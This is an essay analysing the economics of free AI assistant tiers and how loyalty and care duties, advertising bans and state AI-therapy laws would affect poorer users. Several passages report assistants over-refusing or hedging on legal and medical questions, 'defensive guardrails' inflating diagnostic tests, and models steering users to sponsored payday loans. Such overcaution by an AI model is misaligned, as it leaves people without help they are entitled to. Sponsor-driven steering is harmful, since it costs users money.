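OpenAI spent around $4 billion in 2025 on computing power to answer free users, or 40–50% of what it spent on answering all users, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), which draws on reporting by the technology news site The Information. OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified, show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, but Zitron's summary of them, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, has no separate line for free users. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI has counted part of the cost of free users as sales and marketing, since the free version is its main way of finding subscribers.

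ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the end of 2025. Dividing $4 billion by that number gives $4.44 per user for the year, or 37 cents a month. The true figure is higher because there were fewer users for most of the year; with an average of 600 million free users, it would be 56 cents a month.

Advertising does not yet cover that cost. At $2 billion a year, it brings in an average of about 15 cents a month for each of the 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT without paying. Even at the Cyber Monday pace, it would bring in 23 cents. A user in a rich country is probably worth many times more to advertisers than one in a poor country.

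### When a free tier pays for itself

A free tier covers its costs if:

(1 − λ)r + v ≥ c + k + F/N

On the left, r is the monthly income from third parties per free user, λ is the share of that income that a loyalty rule removes, and v is the expected value of users who later subscribe. On the right, c is the cost of serving a user, k is the extra cost of care and liability per user, F is the provider's fixed monthly cost of compliance, and N is its number of free users.

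The term v is the expected profit, per free user per month, from free users who go on to subscribe. Suppose one free user in 200 subscribes each month, and each subscriber brings in £60 of profit before cancelling. Then v is £60 ÷ 200, or 30p. A provider may therefore lose money answering free users' questions and still profit from its free tier overall.

The following table uses invented figures, with r = £1.50, v = £0.30 and c = £1.00 a month. It leaves out k and F for now.

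| Rule | Third-party income kept | Margin per free user each month |
|---|---|---|
| None | £1.50 | £0.80 |
| Rule against steering, removing a fifth of third-party income | £1.20 | £0.50 |
| Stricter rule, removing half | £0.75 | £0.05 |
| Full ban | £0 | −£0.70 |

The free tier breaks even when the rule removes about 53% of third-party income. Under a full ban it loses 70p a month on each user, and would make a profit only if the monthly cost of serving each user fell below 30p.

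ChatGPT's real position is different because its advertising is so new. It earns about 15 cents a month from a free user who cost 37 to 56 cents to serve in 2025, so the free tier already relies on future subscribers and investors. A full ban today would widen the gap that OpenAI has to cover. The invented figures are closer to what a mature advertising business might earn. Sevilla and colleagues thought advertisements could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year with no growth in users, and the top of that range would be nearly $1.50 a month for each free user. If OpenAI reaches that level, it will probably have used the income to fund a more generous free tier, and a ban would then take away much more.

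### How much income a loyalty rule would remove

The share λ depends on how a provider makes its money as well as on how strict the rule is. Suppose £1.20 of the £1.50 comes from advertisements shown beside answers and 30p from referral and checkout fees. A rule that bars payment for recommendations removes the 30p, which is the one-fifth share in the table. For a provider that relies on a cut of every sale, as Meta intends to do with Muse, the same rule would remove nearly all its revenue.

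A narrower rule, which allows the cut but forbids harmful steering, might cost Meta little. Meta could charge every seller the same percentage, much as the FSA required advisers to charge the same for recommending similar products. It would then have no reason to make Muse favour one shop over another at the same price. But it would still earn more when the user bought something expensive, and nothing when she didn't buy. British advisers who collect a fee only when the client invests have the same conflict of interest.

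A rule against steering would still allow advertisements beside an answer if they are separate from it, as OpenAI says they are. But a duty to use data only for the user's task, as the Stanford brief proposes, could cut their value, because OpenAI uses the conversation to choose which advertisements to show, as *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) points out. A fund company would pay much more to reach somebody who has just asked what to do with £15,000 than to reach a random adult. If half of users refused consent, and an untargeted advertisement were worth half as much as a targeted one, the £1.20 from advertising would fall by a quarter, to 90p. With referral fees lost as well, the margin would fall from 80p to 20p.

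The Stanford duties would also apply only to tasks that a user delegates. At OpenAI, which reserves Dots for paying customers, the duties would mostly affect people whose subscriptions can help cover the cost. At Meta, they would affect a free product. Poorer users are therefore most exposed where a provider gives an agent away and earns its money from what the agent buys.

### Why an assistant is not a human adviser

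A provider that loses its advertisers has to find the money somewhere else, much as British advisers did when they lost commissions, but the sums are much smaller. A British firm spends about £1,000 on taking on a client, which would pay for 83 years of an assistant's answers at £1 a month. An adviser who charges the average initial fee falls £640 short on a client with £15,000, while the provider in the invented example falls £8.40 a year short on each user under a full ban.

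A saver with £500 costs an assistant's provider the same as one with £500,000, so there is no equivalent of the £42,000 below which an adviser's initial charge doesn't cover the adviser's costs. A subscription of £8.40 a year would make up for a total ban. Many people would refuse to pay even that, given that a visible fee put people off in Kramer's Dutch experiment.

A provider can also respond by giving free users less. When OpenAI launched advertisements, it let free users turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day, as Ji and colleagues describe. In the invented example, a provider facing a full ban could break even by cutting the free allowance by 70% or by sending free users to a smaller model. Its number of users might barely change, so a regulator who counted only users would miss most of the damage.

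#### Asking the right questions costs very little

Care is expensive for advisers mainly because it takes their time, but an assistant can ask the same questions about debts, income and plans for less than a cent. TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI charges developers $0.20 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to its GPT-5.6 Luna model and $1.20 per million that the model writes. If a proper inquiry into the saver's finances took an extra 5,000 tokens of reading and 2,000 of writing, it would cost about a third of a cent.

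The duty of care costs much more per user if it requires a person to check conversations. Suppose each user has one conversation a month about money, and a qualified person must check one in 50 of these at a cost of £10 per check. This would add 20p per user per month to k, which is two fifths of the 50p margin under the rule against steering. For a large service, testing a model before release and monitoring it with other software would be much cheaper per user. Regulators who want free assistants to be careful therefore have good reason to judge providers on results and let them choose their methods.

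### Liability and insurance

The cost of liability may be harder to absorb than the cost of the extra questions. In 2019/20, about one client in every 2,500 took a complaint about an adviser to the Ombudsman. If an assistant's users complained at the same rate, and each case cost the provider £3,000 on average (an invented figure that includes cases the provider won), the cost would be £1.20 per user per year, or 10p a month.

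For the typical adviser, £1.20 is about 0.06% of the £2,000 a year that an average client brings in. For a provider whose free users are each worth £1.50 a month to advertisers, the same risk would take about 7% of the £18 a year that each one brings in. It would take most of what ChatGPT currently earns in a year from showing advertisements to one free user. Users would probably complain less often than advisers' clients do, since most of them ask about smaller matters. But a provider would get complaints from strangers, some of whom will have invented their losses, whereas an adviser knows all 150 of their clients.

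A single error can also harm many users at once. Suppose an update leads an assistant to misstate a pension rule, and 1% of its 100 million users each lose £50. The provider owes £50 million, or 50p per user. A rival with one million users and the same fault owes £500,000, also 50p per user. The smaller company is less likely to have another business that can pay the bill, so it needs insurance more.

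Insurers dislike the risk that one AI provider's mistake will cause many losses at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that insurers could cope with a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not with thousands of losses from one provider's mistake. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions matter most to an ordinary business that builds an assistant on somebody else's model, because its existing policy may no longer cover the assistant's mistakes.

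By contrast, some underwriters at Lloyd's of London began in 2025 to cover losses from faulty AI tools, through a start-up called Armilla. Large providers can also set money aside for losses or negotiate special terms with insurers. If a new duty of care took effect before ordinary cover was easy to buy, it would hurt small providers first, however good their assistants were.

The size of the liability also depends on how lawmakers write the duty. Greenwood thinks providers have a legitimate worry that full liability as a user's agent would be unworkable. He proposes limiting the duty, including by requiring human confirmation before large transactions. A £200 ceiling on unconfirmed purchases keeps the cost of most single errors low. It protects a saver less if she moves £15,000 because of an assistant's answer, since the advice causes the harm and she makes the transaction herself.

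### Fixed costs favour large providers

Some compliance costs don't depend on how many users a provider has. They include legal advice, a testing programme, audits and perhaps authorisation from a regulator. Suppose these cost £2 million a month, another invented figure, and the provider's margin is the 50p that remains under the rule against steering.

| Free users | Fixed cost per user each month | Margin after fixed cost |
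|---|---|---|
| 100 million | £0.02 | £0.48 |
| 10 million | £0.20 | £0.30 |
| 1 million | £2.00 | −£1.50 |

The provider needs at least four million free users to break even, or five million if care and liability add 10p per user. A rule that closed a small competitor would barely affect a large company. Small advice firms in Britain faced a smaller disadvantage, because a firm's main new expense was training its advisers, which rose with the size of the firm.

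But £2 million a month would pay for about 240 compliance staff at £100,000 a year each, and a company with a million users would not hire that many. In a study for the European Commission on what became the EU's AI Act, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. If the higher set-up cost is spread over three years, the total is roughly €15,000 a month, which is 1.5 cents per user for a company with a million users and €1.51 for one with 10,000. Companies that have to meet several sets of rules would pay more, and such forecasts can be wrong in either direction (British firms' compliance costs after 2012 came in below the forecast). Still, a duty on that scale would threaten hobby projects and very young companies much more than established small ones.

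Privacy law provides the best evidence so far of how such rules affect online competition. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and found that within a week of that date they used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

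The effect on apps seems to have been larger. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store left after the law took effect, and that launches of new ones fell by half. Many free apps depend on advertising that uses personal data. Some probably left because they had lost income and others because they were too small to justify the legal work, so λ and F in the condition above probably both contributed. Neither study involves a duty of loyalty, and users may not miss an app that made its money by selling their data. But together the studies make it hard to believe that a strict rule would affect large and small providers equally.

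A small company can avoid part of the fixed cost by building on a large provider's model, if the provider has already paid for the testing. Mills expects AI to lower barriers to entry in financial services, but also to leave firms dependent on a few suppliers with power over them. A duty of care could strengthen both effects. A supplier that can certify its model as safe for financial questions has a valuable product and can set its price.

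### Would falling costs keep assistants free?

ChatGPT's free tier ran for more than three years without advertising, so a provider can offer a free assistant with no third-party income. Investors and paying customers covered the cost, but they may not do so indefinitely. The market-research firm Sacra cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it brings in between 2026 and 2030. Most of that is unrelated to free users, but a company with such a large deficit will scrutinize every service that loses money.

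Falling costs are a better reason for optimism. The Luna prices above reflect an 80% cut in July. If c fell by 80% in the invented example, from £1.00 to 20p, the free tier would make 10p a month from each user even under a full ban, enough to pay for a modest amount of liability. OpenAI's own costs may not have fallen as much as its prices. But Sevilla and colleagues expect better algorithms to make models many times cheaper to run each year, so a provider could probably soon afford to give away an assistant as good as today's free one.

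OpenAI's total cost of running its models was $8.4 billion in 2025 and is projected to reach $14.1 billion in 2026, according to Sacra. Some of the rise comes from new users and business customers, and some presumably comes from people using better models for longer tasks. If free users come to expect what subscribers had a year earlier, c might fall slowly or not at all. A ban on third-party income would then leave them with a free assistant that was adequate by 2026 standards but further behind the paid one.

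Ji and colleagues give another reason why cheap computing might not be enough. They model a provider with no competitors that chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising for each of its plans. Users differ in how much they value quality, and the provider cannot see who is who. If it improves its cheapest plan, some people on the expensive plan will switch down, and it has to cut the expensive plan's price to keep them. So the gain from serving a user who values quality at θ (theta) is smaller than θ. It is:

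θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

Here F(θ) is the share of users who value quality less than θ does (not the fixed cost above), and f(θ) is how common users at θ are. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expression becomes 2θ − 1, which is negative for everybody below one half. Without advertising, the provider would offer nothing useful to the bottom half of its users, however little they cost to serve, because a good cheap plan would draw away some of its subscribers. Advertising changes this by bringing in revenue from those users directly.

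In the free-tier condition, v can be negative. The invented 30p includes the free users who later subscribe but leaves out the subscribers who would never have paid if the free version had been better. A provider under a full ban would have a strong reason to keep its free assistant just good enough to advertise the paid one.

Unlimited advertising also hurts some users in the model. Some of those who see the most advertisements gain, but those on the middle and premium plans lose, because the provider makes the middle plans worse and can then charge more for the version without advertisements. In some settings, users as a whole do better with a moderate limit on advertising than with a ban or no limit. This result depends on Ji and colleagues' assumptions about costs and advertising, and a limit on the amount of advertising differs from a rule against biased answers. Still, it suggests that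 how much third-party income a rule allows matters more than whether it allows any.

Competition weakens the argument about subscriptions, because a provider that makes its free assistant worse to protect its paid one may lose its users to a company that does not. It is therefore reasonable to expect that some company would keep offering good free help even under a strict rule. But competition also lowers the profit on subscriptions, which has to replace the income from advertising.

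Companies with another profitable business, such as Google with search or Meta with social networks, are best placed to keep an assistant free. A ban that covered only the assistant's own income would hurt them less than OpenAI. In 2012 Britain also stopped fund companies from using their other business to pay for advice. A government that copied the whole British rule would have to decide whether Google could still fund its assistant from search advertising. If it could not, the free tiers most likely to survive a ban would also be at risk.

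## Who would lose an assistant, and what would they use instead?

If strict duties led providers to cut back their free assistants, those hurt most would be people who use one because they cannot get professional help. They are a minority of users, but poorer, younger and uninsured people are over-represented among them. The little evidence from specialist AI tools that have already closed to some users suggests that many of those users go without or turn to general-purpose assistants whose providers owe them weaker duties.

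### Who relies on free assistants

Mills estimates that about nine million UK adults use general-purpose AI tools for help with money. That is roughly twice as many as took regulated advice in 2024. Only 11% of AI users pay for a tool outside work, so most of this help probably comes from free tiers.

The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports the survey that Mills used, for which the research firm Yonder questioned 5,026 bank account holders in April 2026. Among those who used AI for a financial task, 72% asked it to explain or summarise something and 61% asked it to suggest what they should do.

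People used AI most for matters on which they might once have wanted an adviser. AI helped 34% of those who had shopped for investments, 29% of those who had looked at pensions and 45% of those who had sought debt advice. The debt figure comes from only about 100 people, so it could be off by ten points either way. Of the investors who used AI, 78% compared its answer with other sources and 18% followed its suggestion, but only 13% spoke to a person at a financial firm.

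Yonder also asked people if they would use AI services that do not exist yet. For a service that reviews their accounts and recommends what to do, 36% said they would. The share fell to 30% for one that also acts if the user approves each step, and to 20% for one that acts alone within goals the user has set. The FCA equates that 20% with 11 million adults, but 68% said they would not use such a service.

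Among people with a household income below £15,000, 14% would let AI act alone, compared with 26% of those on £70,000 to £100,000. Age probably explains some of the gap, since hardly any pensioners liked the idea. But 28% of people the survey classed as financially vulnerable would let AI act alone. A rule that reduced free financial help might therefore take little from the poorest households as a whole but a good deal from financially vulnerable people.

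The evidence on health advice comes from the US, where KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32% of adults had asked AI for it in the past year. Better-off and better-educated adults do so more often, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. They mostly have other options, but about a fifth of all the adults who had asked AI told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for doing so. That is about 6% of all US adults, or 16 million people.

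West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), based on a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults, shows that this reason varies sharply with income.

| Group | What they reported | Share | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults earning under $24,000 who had recently used AI for health | Used it because they could not pay for a doctor | 32% | 2% of those earning $180,000 or more |
| US adults under 30 who had used AI for health | Lack of a regular provider or appointment was a major reason | 38% | 6% of those aged 50 and over |
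| US adults without health insurance | Used AI for mental health advice in the past year | 30% | 14% of those with insurance |
| Financially vulnerable UK adults | Would let AI act alone on their finances | 28% | 20% of all adults |

In the Gallup survey, 84% of recent users still saw a provider, but 14% skipped a visit they would otherwise have made, because of what the AI told them. People seem most likely to rely on AI alone for mental health. Only 42% of people who had asked it about their mental health told KFF that they later saw a professional, compared with 58% of those who had asked about physical health.

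There is much less evidence on legal help. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service, using only a small sample, estimates that AI contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments of complaints. The Ombudsman thinks AI helped some people argue more clearly, but other responses took its staff a long time to check. People don't need a lawyer to use the Ombudsman, so without an assistant many would probably have written their own letters.

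### What users think protects them

In the FCA's survey, 26% of people said general-purpose AI tools were a reliable source of financial information or advice, as did 57% of those who already used AI for money matters. But 67% of all consumers were highly concerned that AI in financial services would leave them unprotected if something went wrong.

People worry about protection, but many do not know how much they have. Yonder asked what somebody could do if investment advice from a tool such as ChatGPT went wrong. Only 40% knew that there was no formal way to get redress. Another 21% wrongly thought the person could complain to the Ombudsman, to the provider, which would have to consider the complaint fairly, or to both. The rest did not know. People who used AI for their own finances were no better informed, and 41% of them chose a wrong answer.

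About a fifth of consumers use AI regularly and trust it to admit what it doesn't know or to avoid misleading them. Of these, 39% wrongly thought they could complain, compared with 18% of more sceptical regular users. Half of the trusting users would let AI act alone with their money.

This is a problem for Greenwood's idea of selling loyalty as an extra. Users who believe they can already go to the Ombudsman have little reason to pay for it, so the people who most need the protected version may be the least likely to buy it.

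### How providers respond without raising the price

If a free tier stops covering its costs, the provider can keep it free but offer less. The best recent examples come from American states that have restricted AI therapy. These laws are mostly bans, which are much harsher than a duty of care, so they show how providers behave when the rules leave them few options.

In August 2025, Illinois barred anyone from offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it, according to *Illinois Bans AI Therapy* from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Fines run up to $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada, which passed a similar law that year. Five more states followed in 2026, bringing the total to seven by November (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). The new laws vary in strictness, as *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in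 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) describes. Vermont's law stops AI from delivering mental health services independently, while Tennessee's applies to systems that present themselves as qualified professionals.

#### Leaving

Slingshot AI blocked people in Illinois from using its therapy chatbot, Ash. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) reports that the app showed them a message that blamed "misguided legislation" and urged them to email their legislators. In January 2026, about six months after launching Ash in the UK, Slingshot withdrew it there too, citing concerns that it broke the rules, according to *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT* (Aguilar, 2026).

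OpenEvidence, a tool doctors use to look up medical research, left the UK and the EU that April. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* reports that the company gave "regulatory uncertainty" as its reason. Both companies had an interest in blaming regulators, and the legal work may not have been worth doing for a small market. But a large provider could more easily afford that work, so specialist tools would probably be withdrawn first.

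#### Changing the label

Earkick stayed in Illinois, but in September 2025 it changed its website's description of its chatbot from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Its chief executive told Shastri that the Illinois law was "very muddy". Users kept the service and may not have noticed any difference. The FSA feared similar relabelling when it banned commission.

#### Refusing or hedging

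A bill in New York would give chatbot companies a strong reason to refuse questions. Dechert reported that it had reached the Senate floor by March 2026 but still had to pass both chambers. The bill would bar a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed professional may give, in law and several other fields. Users could sue for their losses, and Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that a notice saying the chatbot is not human would be no defence. The easiest way to comply would be to decline anything that sounds like a legal or medical problem. That would hurt a tenant facing eviction who cannot afford a lawyer more than a landlord who already has one.

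Providers can also keep answering but say less. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment in healthcare, found that patients who had used a chatbot to prepare for an appointment had more diagnostic tests and fewer prescriptions, which the researchers attributed to "defensive guardrails encoded in AI training". In the following months, testing was still 1.6 percentage points higher, but the drop in prescriptions faded. Prescribing fell most among doctors who had prescribed the most, so some of the caution may have done patients good. The researchers did not try to judge whether patients were better off overall.

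Assistants were therefore already cautious before any law gave them a duty of care. A provider would lose little by making its assistant more cautious, because other people would bear the consequences. In the saver's case, the most defensive answer is to tell her to see a financial adviser. Few firms would take her on with £15,000, so she would probably still have no advice.

#### Keeping the better service for subscribers

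Mills warns of a two-tier market in which people with more capable assistants get better answers, comparisons and money management. Providers already charge for better models, though no duty forces them to. If they also offered a protected service only to subscribers, about nine in ten of today's UK users would not have access to it.

### What people use instead

*Generic AI or Nothing*, a UK survey, comes closest to direct evidence. It covers 393 adults who had used a purpose-built AI wellbeing app in the 90 days before it left the British market in January 2026, a description that fits Ash. The researchers asked where these people had since gone for emotional support, and the title names the two outcomes they thought most important. The respondents were probably the users who missed the app most, and the survey had no comparison group. Even so, the result is unsurprising, because a general-purpose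 assistant is free, familiar and already on most people's phones.

Switching to a chatbot like ChatGPT may do little harm to somebody who wants to talk through a bad day, but it could be dangerous for somebody who is suicidal. Ash's critics would say that Ash could be dangerous for suicidal people too, and nobody has yet shown that its users were safer than ChatGPT's.

Social media is a likely substitute, particularly for the young. In a KFF poll from June 2026, 17% of people who used social media for health advice said a major reason was the cost of a regular provider or not having one. Among those without insurance, the figure was a third. For financial advice, many users would trust social media less than an assistant. Panayi reports in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media* that 56% of the young investors and would-be investors the FCA surveyed trusted AI tools, while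 29% trusted social media influencers. An influencer can also take money from the company behind a product and knows nothing about the viewer's debts.

A few people could run a model at home, since some AI models can be downloaded and used without a provider on a good enough computer. No advertiser would be paying for the model's recommendations, so they may serve the user better than a commercial assistant's, but nobody would be responsible for its mistakes. This option suits confident users, but 17% of people in the FCA's survey said that not knowing where to start was one of their main barriers to using any AI to manage money.

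The last alternative is to do nothing. The saver would leave £15,000 in cash, and a person with a worrying symptom and no insurance might wait until the problem becomes an emergency.

### When a duty binds only some suppliers

Shastri reports that many of the state therapy laws do not cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, although a great many people use them for therapy. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes Nevada's law, which covers systems "programmed to provide" what would count as professional care if a person gave it. A general-purpose assistant can do much the same thing without having been built for it. Ash complained to its Illinois users that the law there left such chatbots "free to cause harm". The company was defending its business, but the complaint is reasonable.

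British finance has a similar imbalance. Regulated firms told Mills that they cannot give help as personal as an unregulated assistant gives, even now that they can offer targeted support. He calls the result "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that business moves to wherever the rules are lighter. Most of the regulated firms that responded to Mills raised the issue. They would gain from either lighter rules for themselves or stricter rules for their rivals, so their complaint does not show which change would be better.

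Suppose 100 people use a specialist AI tool that is worth £60 a year to each of them. A new duty raises its value to £80 but also leads the company to drop 40 users. Of these, 25 switch to a general-purpose assistant worth £30 a year to each, and 15 stop looking for help. All the figures are invented.

| | Duty on the specialist tool only | Duty on general-purpose assistants too |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people who stay | £4,800 | £4,800 |
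| 25 people who switch | £750 | £1,250 |
| 15 people who stop | £0 | £0 |
| Total (£6,000 before the duty) | £5,550 | £6,050 |

The narrow duty leaves these people £450 worse off overall, even though it improves the product it covers. In the second column, the duty raises the value of the general-purpose assistant from £30 to £50, and the group ends up slightly better off. But if the general-purpose assistant responded by refusing to discuss the subject, the 25 who switched would get nothing and the total would fall to £4,800.

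The effect on people who never used the specialist tool matters much more, because about two thirds of UK adults use AI. A duty on general-purpose assistants could improve the answers that tens of millions of people get, or take those answers away. A duty on specialist tools alone has modest effects, good or bad, and mostly moves people from one source of help to another.

Laws that cover only some assistants also change what suppliers build. A company that has tested its therapy chatbot and says what it is for comes under the law, while one that says less may not. The New York bill would instead cover whoever owns, operates or deploys a chatbot, but exempt a developer that only licenses the technology. OpenAI would be liable for ChatGPT, but a small firm that built a tenants' helpline on OpenAI's model would be solely liable for the helpline.

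Mills notes that some regulated financial firms have put their own apps inside ChatGPT. A customer who gets a bad answer there may not know whether to blame the firm or the assistant's provider.

### The argument that poorer users gain most

Supporters of strict rules reject the idea that bad help is better than none. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws through the National Association of Social Workers, told Shastri that offering people in serious distress a bot because therapists are scarce was "such a privileged position". His association's members compete with the bots, but his argument does not depend on that.

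Poorer users have less chance of catching an assistant's mistakes. Someone who asks it about her health because she cannot pay for a doctor usually cannot check the answer with one. In the Gallup survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, and that figure leaves out unsafe advice they did not notice. Debt charities and consumer bodies told Mills about people who had first asked a general-purpose assistant and got wrong information, which advisers then had to undo. In the experiments by researchers at Washington and Princeton, models recommended sponsored payday loans, which are also a product for people short of money. The same loss also hurts poorer users more, since £500 is 3.3% of a year's income for someone on £15,000 and 0.5% for someone on £100,000.

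This argument and the pricing-out argument can both apply to the same person. Suppose an assistant's useful answers are worth £100 a year to someone with no access to a professional, and its mistakes cost her £30. For someone who already has a doctor and an adviser, the useful answers are worth only £20 because she could get most of them elsewhere, and the mistakes cost £2 because she catches nearly all of them. A duty then halves the cost of mistakes for everyone who keeps the assistant.

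| | No access to a professional | Has a doctor and an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Net value of the assistant now | £70 | £18 |
| Gain from the duty for each person who keeps it | £15 | £1 |
| Loss for each person who no longer has it | £70 | £18 |
| Most people in 100 who could lose it before the group is worse off | 17 | 5 |

On these invented figures, the poorer group gains fifteen times as much from the duty as the richer group, and loses about four times as much if the assistant is withdrawn. A larger share of the poorer group could therefore lose the assistant before the duty harmed the group overall, which supports Hillman's side. But the 17 people who lose the assistant are £70 a year worse off, and they get none of the other 83 people's gains.

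The result also depends on how dangerous the assistant is. If its mistakes cost the first user more than £100 a year, she would be better off if the provider left. This may be true of a chatbot that encourages somebody's delusions, but it is much less likely to be true of an assistant that tells a saver to clear her debts and consider a cheap fund.

A randomised trial at Dartmouth College found that people with anxiety, depression or eating disorders who used a chatbot called Therabot had meaningfully milder symptoms after eight weeks than people who did not use it. A person monitored every conversation and stepped in when the chatbot's reply was harmful, which would be expensive for a free service with millions of users. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the research, wants the field to move more cautiously but worries about outright bans like the one in Illinois, which gives developers no clear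 way to show that an app is safe and effective. Without one, companies have less reason to build careful products.

Duties might also bring in people who now stay away. When the FCA's survey asked what would make people more likely to use AI for their finances, 32% put clear rules protecting them if something went wrong among their top three choices, more than picked any other option. But people often say that safeguards would change their minds and then carry on as before. Another 24% said nothing would persuade them, and they were generally older and on lower incomes. New users attracted by stronger protection would therefore probably have higher incomes than the people the duties are meant to help.

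## Which forms of duty protect people without excluding them?

A rule that stops providers taking money to influence an assistant's answers would probably protect the most people while taking the least away from free users. A duty of care is harder to design, because its expensive parts could make a free tier too expensive to run unless regulators require them only for serious decisions. Strict rules would also exclude fewer people if there were a good free service to fall back on, and Mills has proposed one for the UK.

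The table assumes that a government adopts each design alone.

| Design | Harm it stops | Cost it adds | Who is likely to lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Some hidden conflicts, for users who notice and understand | Almost none | Hardly anyone |
| Ban on harmful steering, with labelled advertisements allowed | Biased answers | Lost referral income, testing | Users of free agents that live on a cut of sales |
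| Ban on all third-party income | Biased answers and the incentive behind them | All advertising and referral income | Users of free tiers that have no other source of money |
| Duties on delegated acts only | Bad or unauthorised purchases and transfers | Approval steps, records | Few people, mostly users of free agents |
| Duties on finance and health only | Bias and carelessness where losses are large | Testing and liability in those subjects | People whose questions providers start to refuse |
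| Care that rises with the stakes | Serious careless mistakes | Checks on a small share of conversations | People with urgent problems, if providers turn them away |
| Safe harbour for providers that pass set tests | Failures that the tests can detect | Testing, offset by lower liability | Users of small specialist tools, if the tests are expensive |
| Shared redress or insurance fund | None directly, but it compensates users | A levy on every provider | Few people, if the levy rises with size |

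### Does disclosure work?

Disclosure requires little more than a line of text from a provider, so nobody would lose a free assistant because of it. But it did little to protect British investors before 2013.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can make the advice worse. Students estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, with help from an adviser who had examined it closely. When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high estimates, they suggested about $20 if the students did not know about this incentive and about $24 if they did. The students who knew discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

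Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. An adviser may feel that the warning entitles him to push harder, and he may exaggerate because he expects the listener to discount what he says. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or change their minds later.

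This pressure is probably weaker with an AI assistant, since few users worry about insulting software. Once a notice is in place, though, the managers who decide how far the assistant favours sponsors might feel the same sense of entitlement.

The closest test with AI is *GenAI Advertising* (2024), in which Tang and colleagues put advertisements inside a chatbot's answers and showed them to 179 people. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and rated answers containing unlabelled ones more highly. When they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative. A label therefore usefully changes how people feel about an answer, but the saver with £15,000 still would not know which better fund the assistant left out.

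Disclosure may do more to change companies' behaviour than users'. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. But the rule has to cover every competing product and seller. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent trained customers to insurance agents in India and found that when agents had to disclose their commission on one type of policy, they switched to recommending other high-commission policies whose commissions they did not have to disclose. Lacko and Pappalardo (2004) tested a proposal to make mortgage brokers, but not lenders, disclose their pay in an experiment for the FTC. The disclosure led some borrowers to reject the broker's loan when it was the cheaper one.

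Disclosure is worth requiring from every provider, mainly because it might discourage some paid arrangements, but it is too weak to be the only protection.

### Paid answers and labelled advertisements

A ban on harmful steering goes further. It has a precedent in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which already forbids the largest online platforms from favouring their own products over rivals', as Genasci Smith and colleagues note. Harm would be difficult to establish, though, since a loss of a few pounds per person is easy to dispute.

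A simpler rule would forbid any payment that affects the content of an answer, whether or not it does harm, but still allow separate, labelled advertisements. In the invented free-tier example, a provider earns £1.50 a month from each user, 30p of it from referral fees, so either rule would cost it at most 30p per user each month. Under the simpler rule, as under the British ban, the regulator would not have to prove harm. The rule would not cover a provider that recommends its own products, because nobody pays it to do so, and those recommendations would still need the harm test.

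A provider that earns money from labelled advertisements still has a reason to keep people talking and to avoid advice that would upset a large advertiser. Only a ban on all third-party income removes this conflict of interest, but in the example the ban turns an 80p monthly margin on each free user into a 70p loss.

A full ban that covered only investments and credit would cost the provider much less. If those subjects brought in a tenth of its third-party income, losing that income would cut the margin from 80p to 65p. The share could be higher, since financial advertisers may pay well above the average, but even at a quarter the provider would still make about 42p. The ban would extend the British rule for advisers to the assistants that now answer many of the same questions, and advertisers of other products, such as holidays and shoes, would still fund the free tier.

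The UK may not need to authorise every AI company to regulate payments for naming financial products in AI-generated answers. Mills points to the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring one activity under the FCA's control if the FCA recommends it. Taking these payments could be such an activity. A provider that didn't take them would have to do almost nothing to comply, so the rule would add little to the fixed costs that burden small companies.

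### Limiting duties to certain acts or subjects

Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply their proposed duties only to delegated acts, starting with finance and health. They argue that companies can balance duties to clients or patients against duties to shareholders, because companies in those sectors already do.

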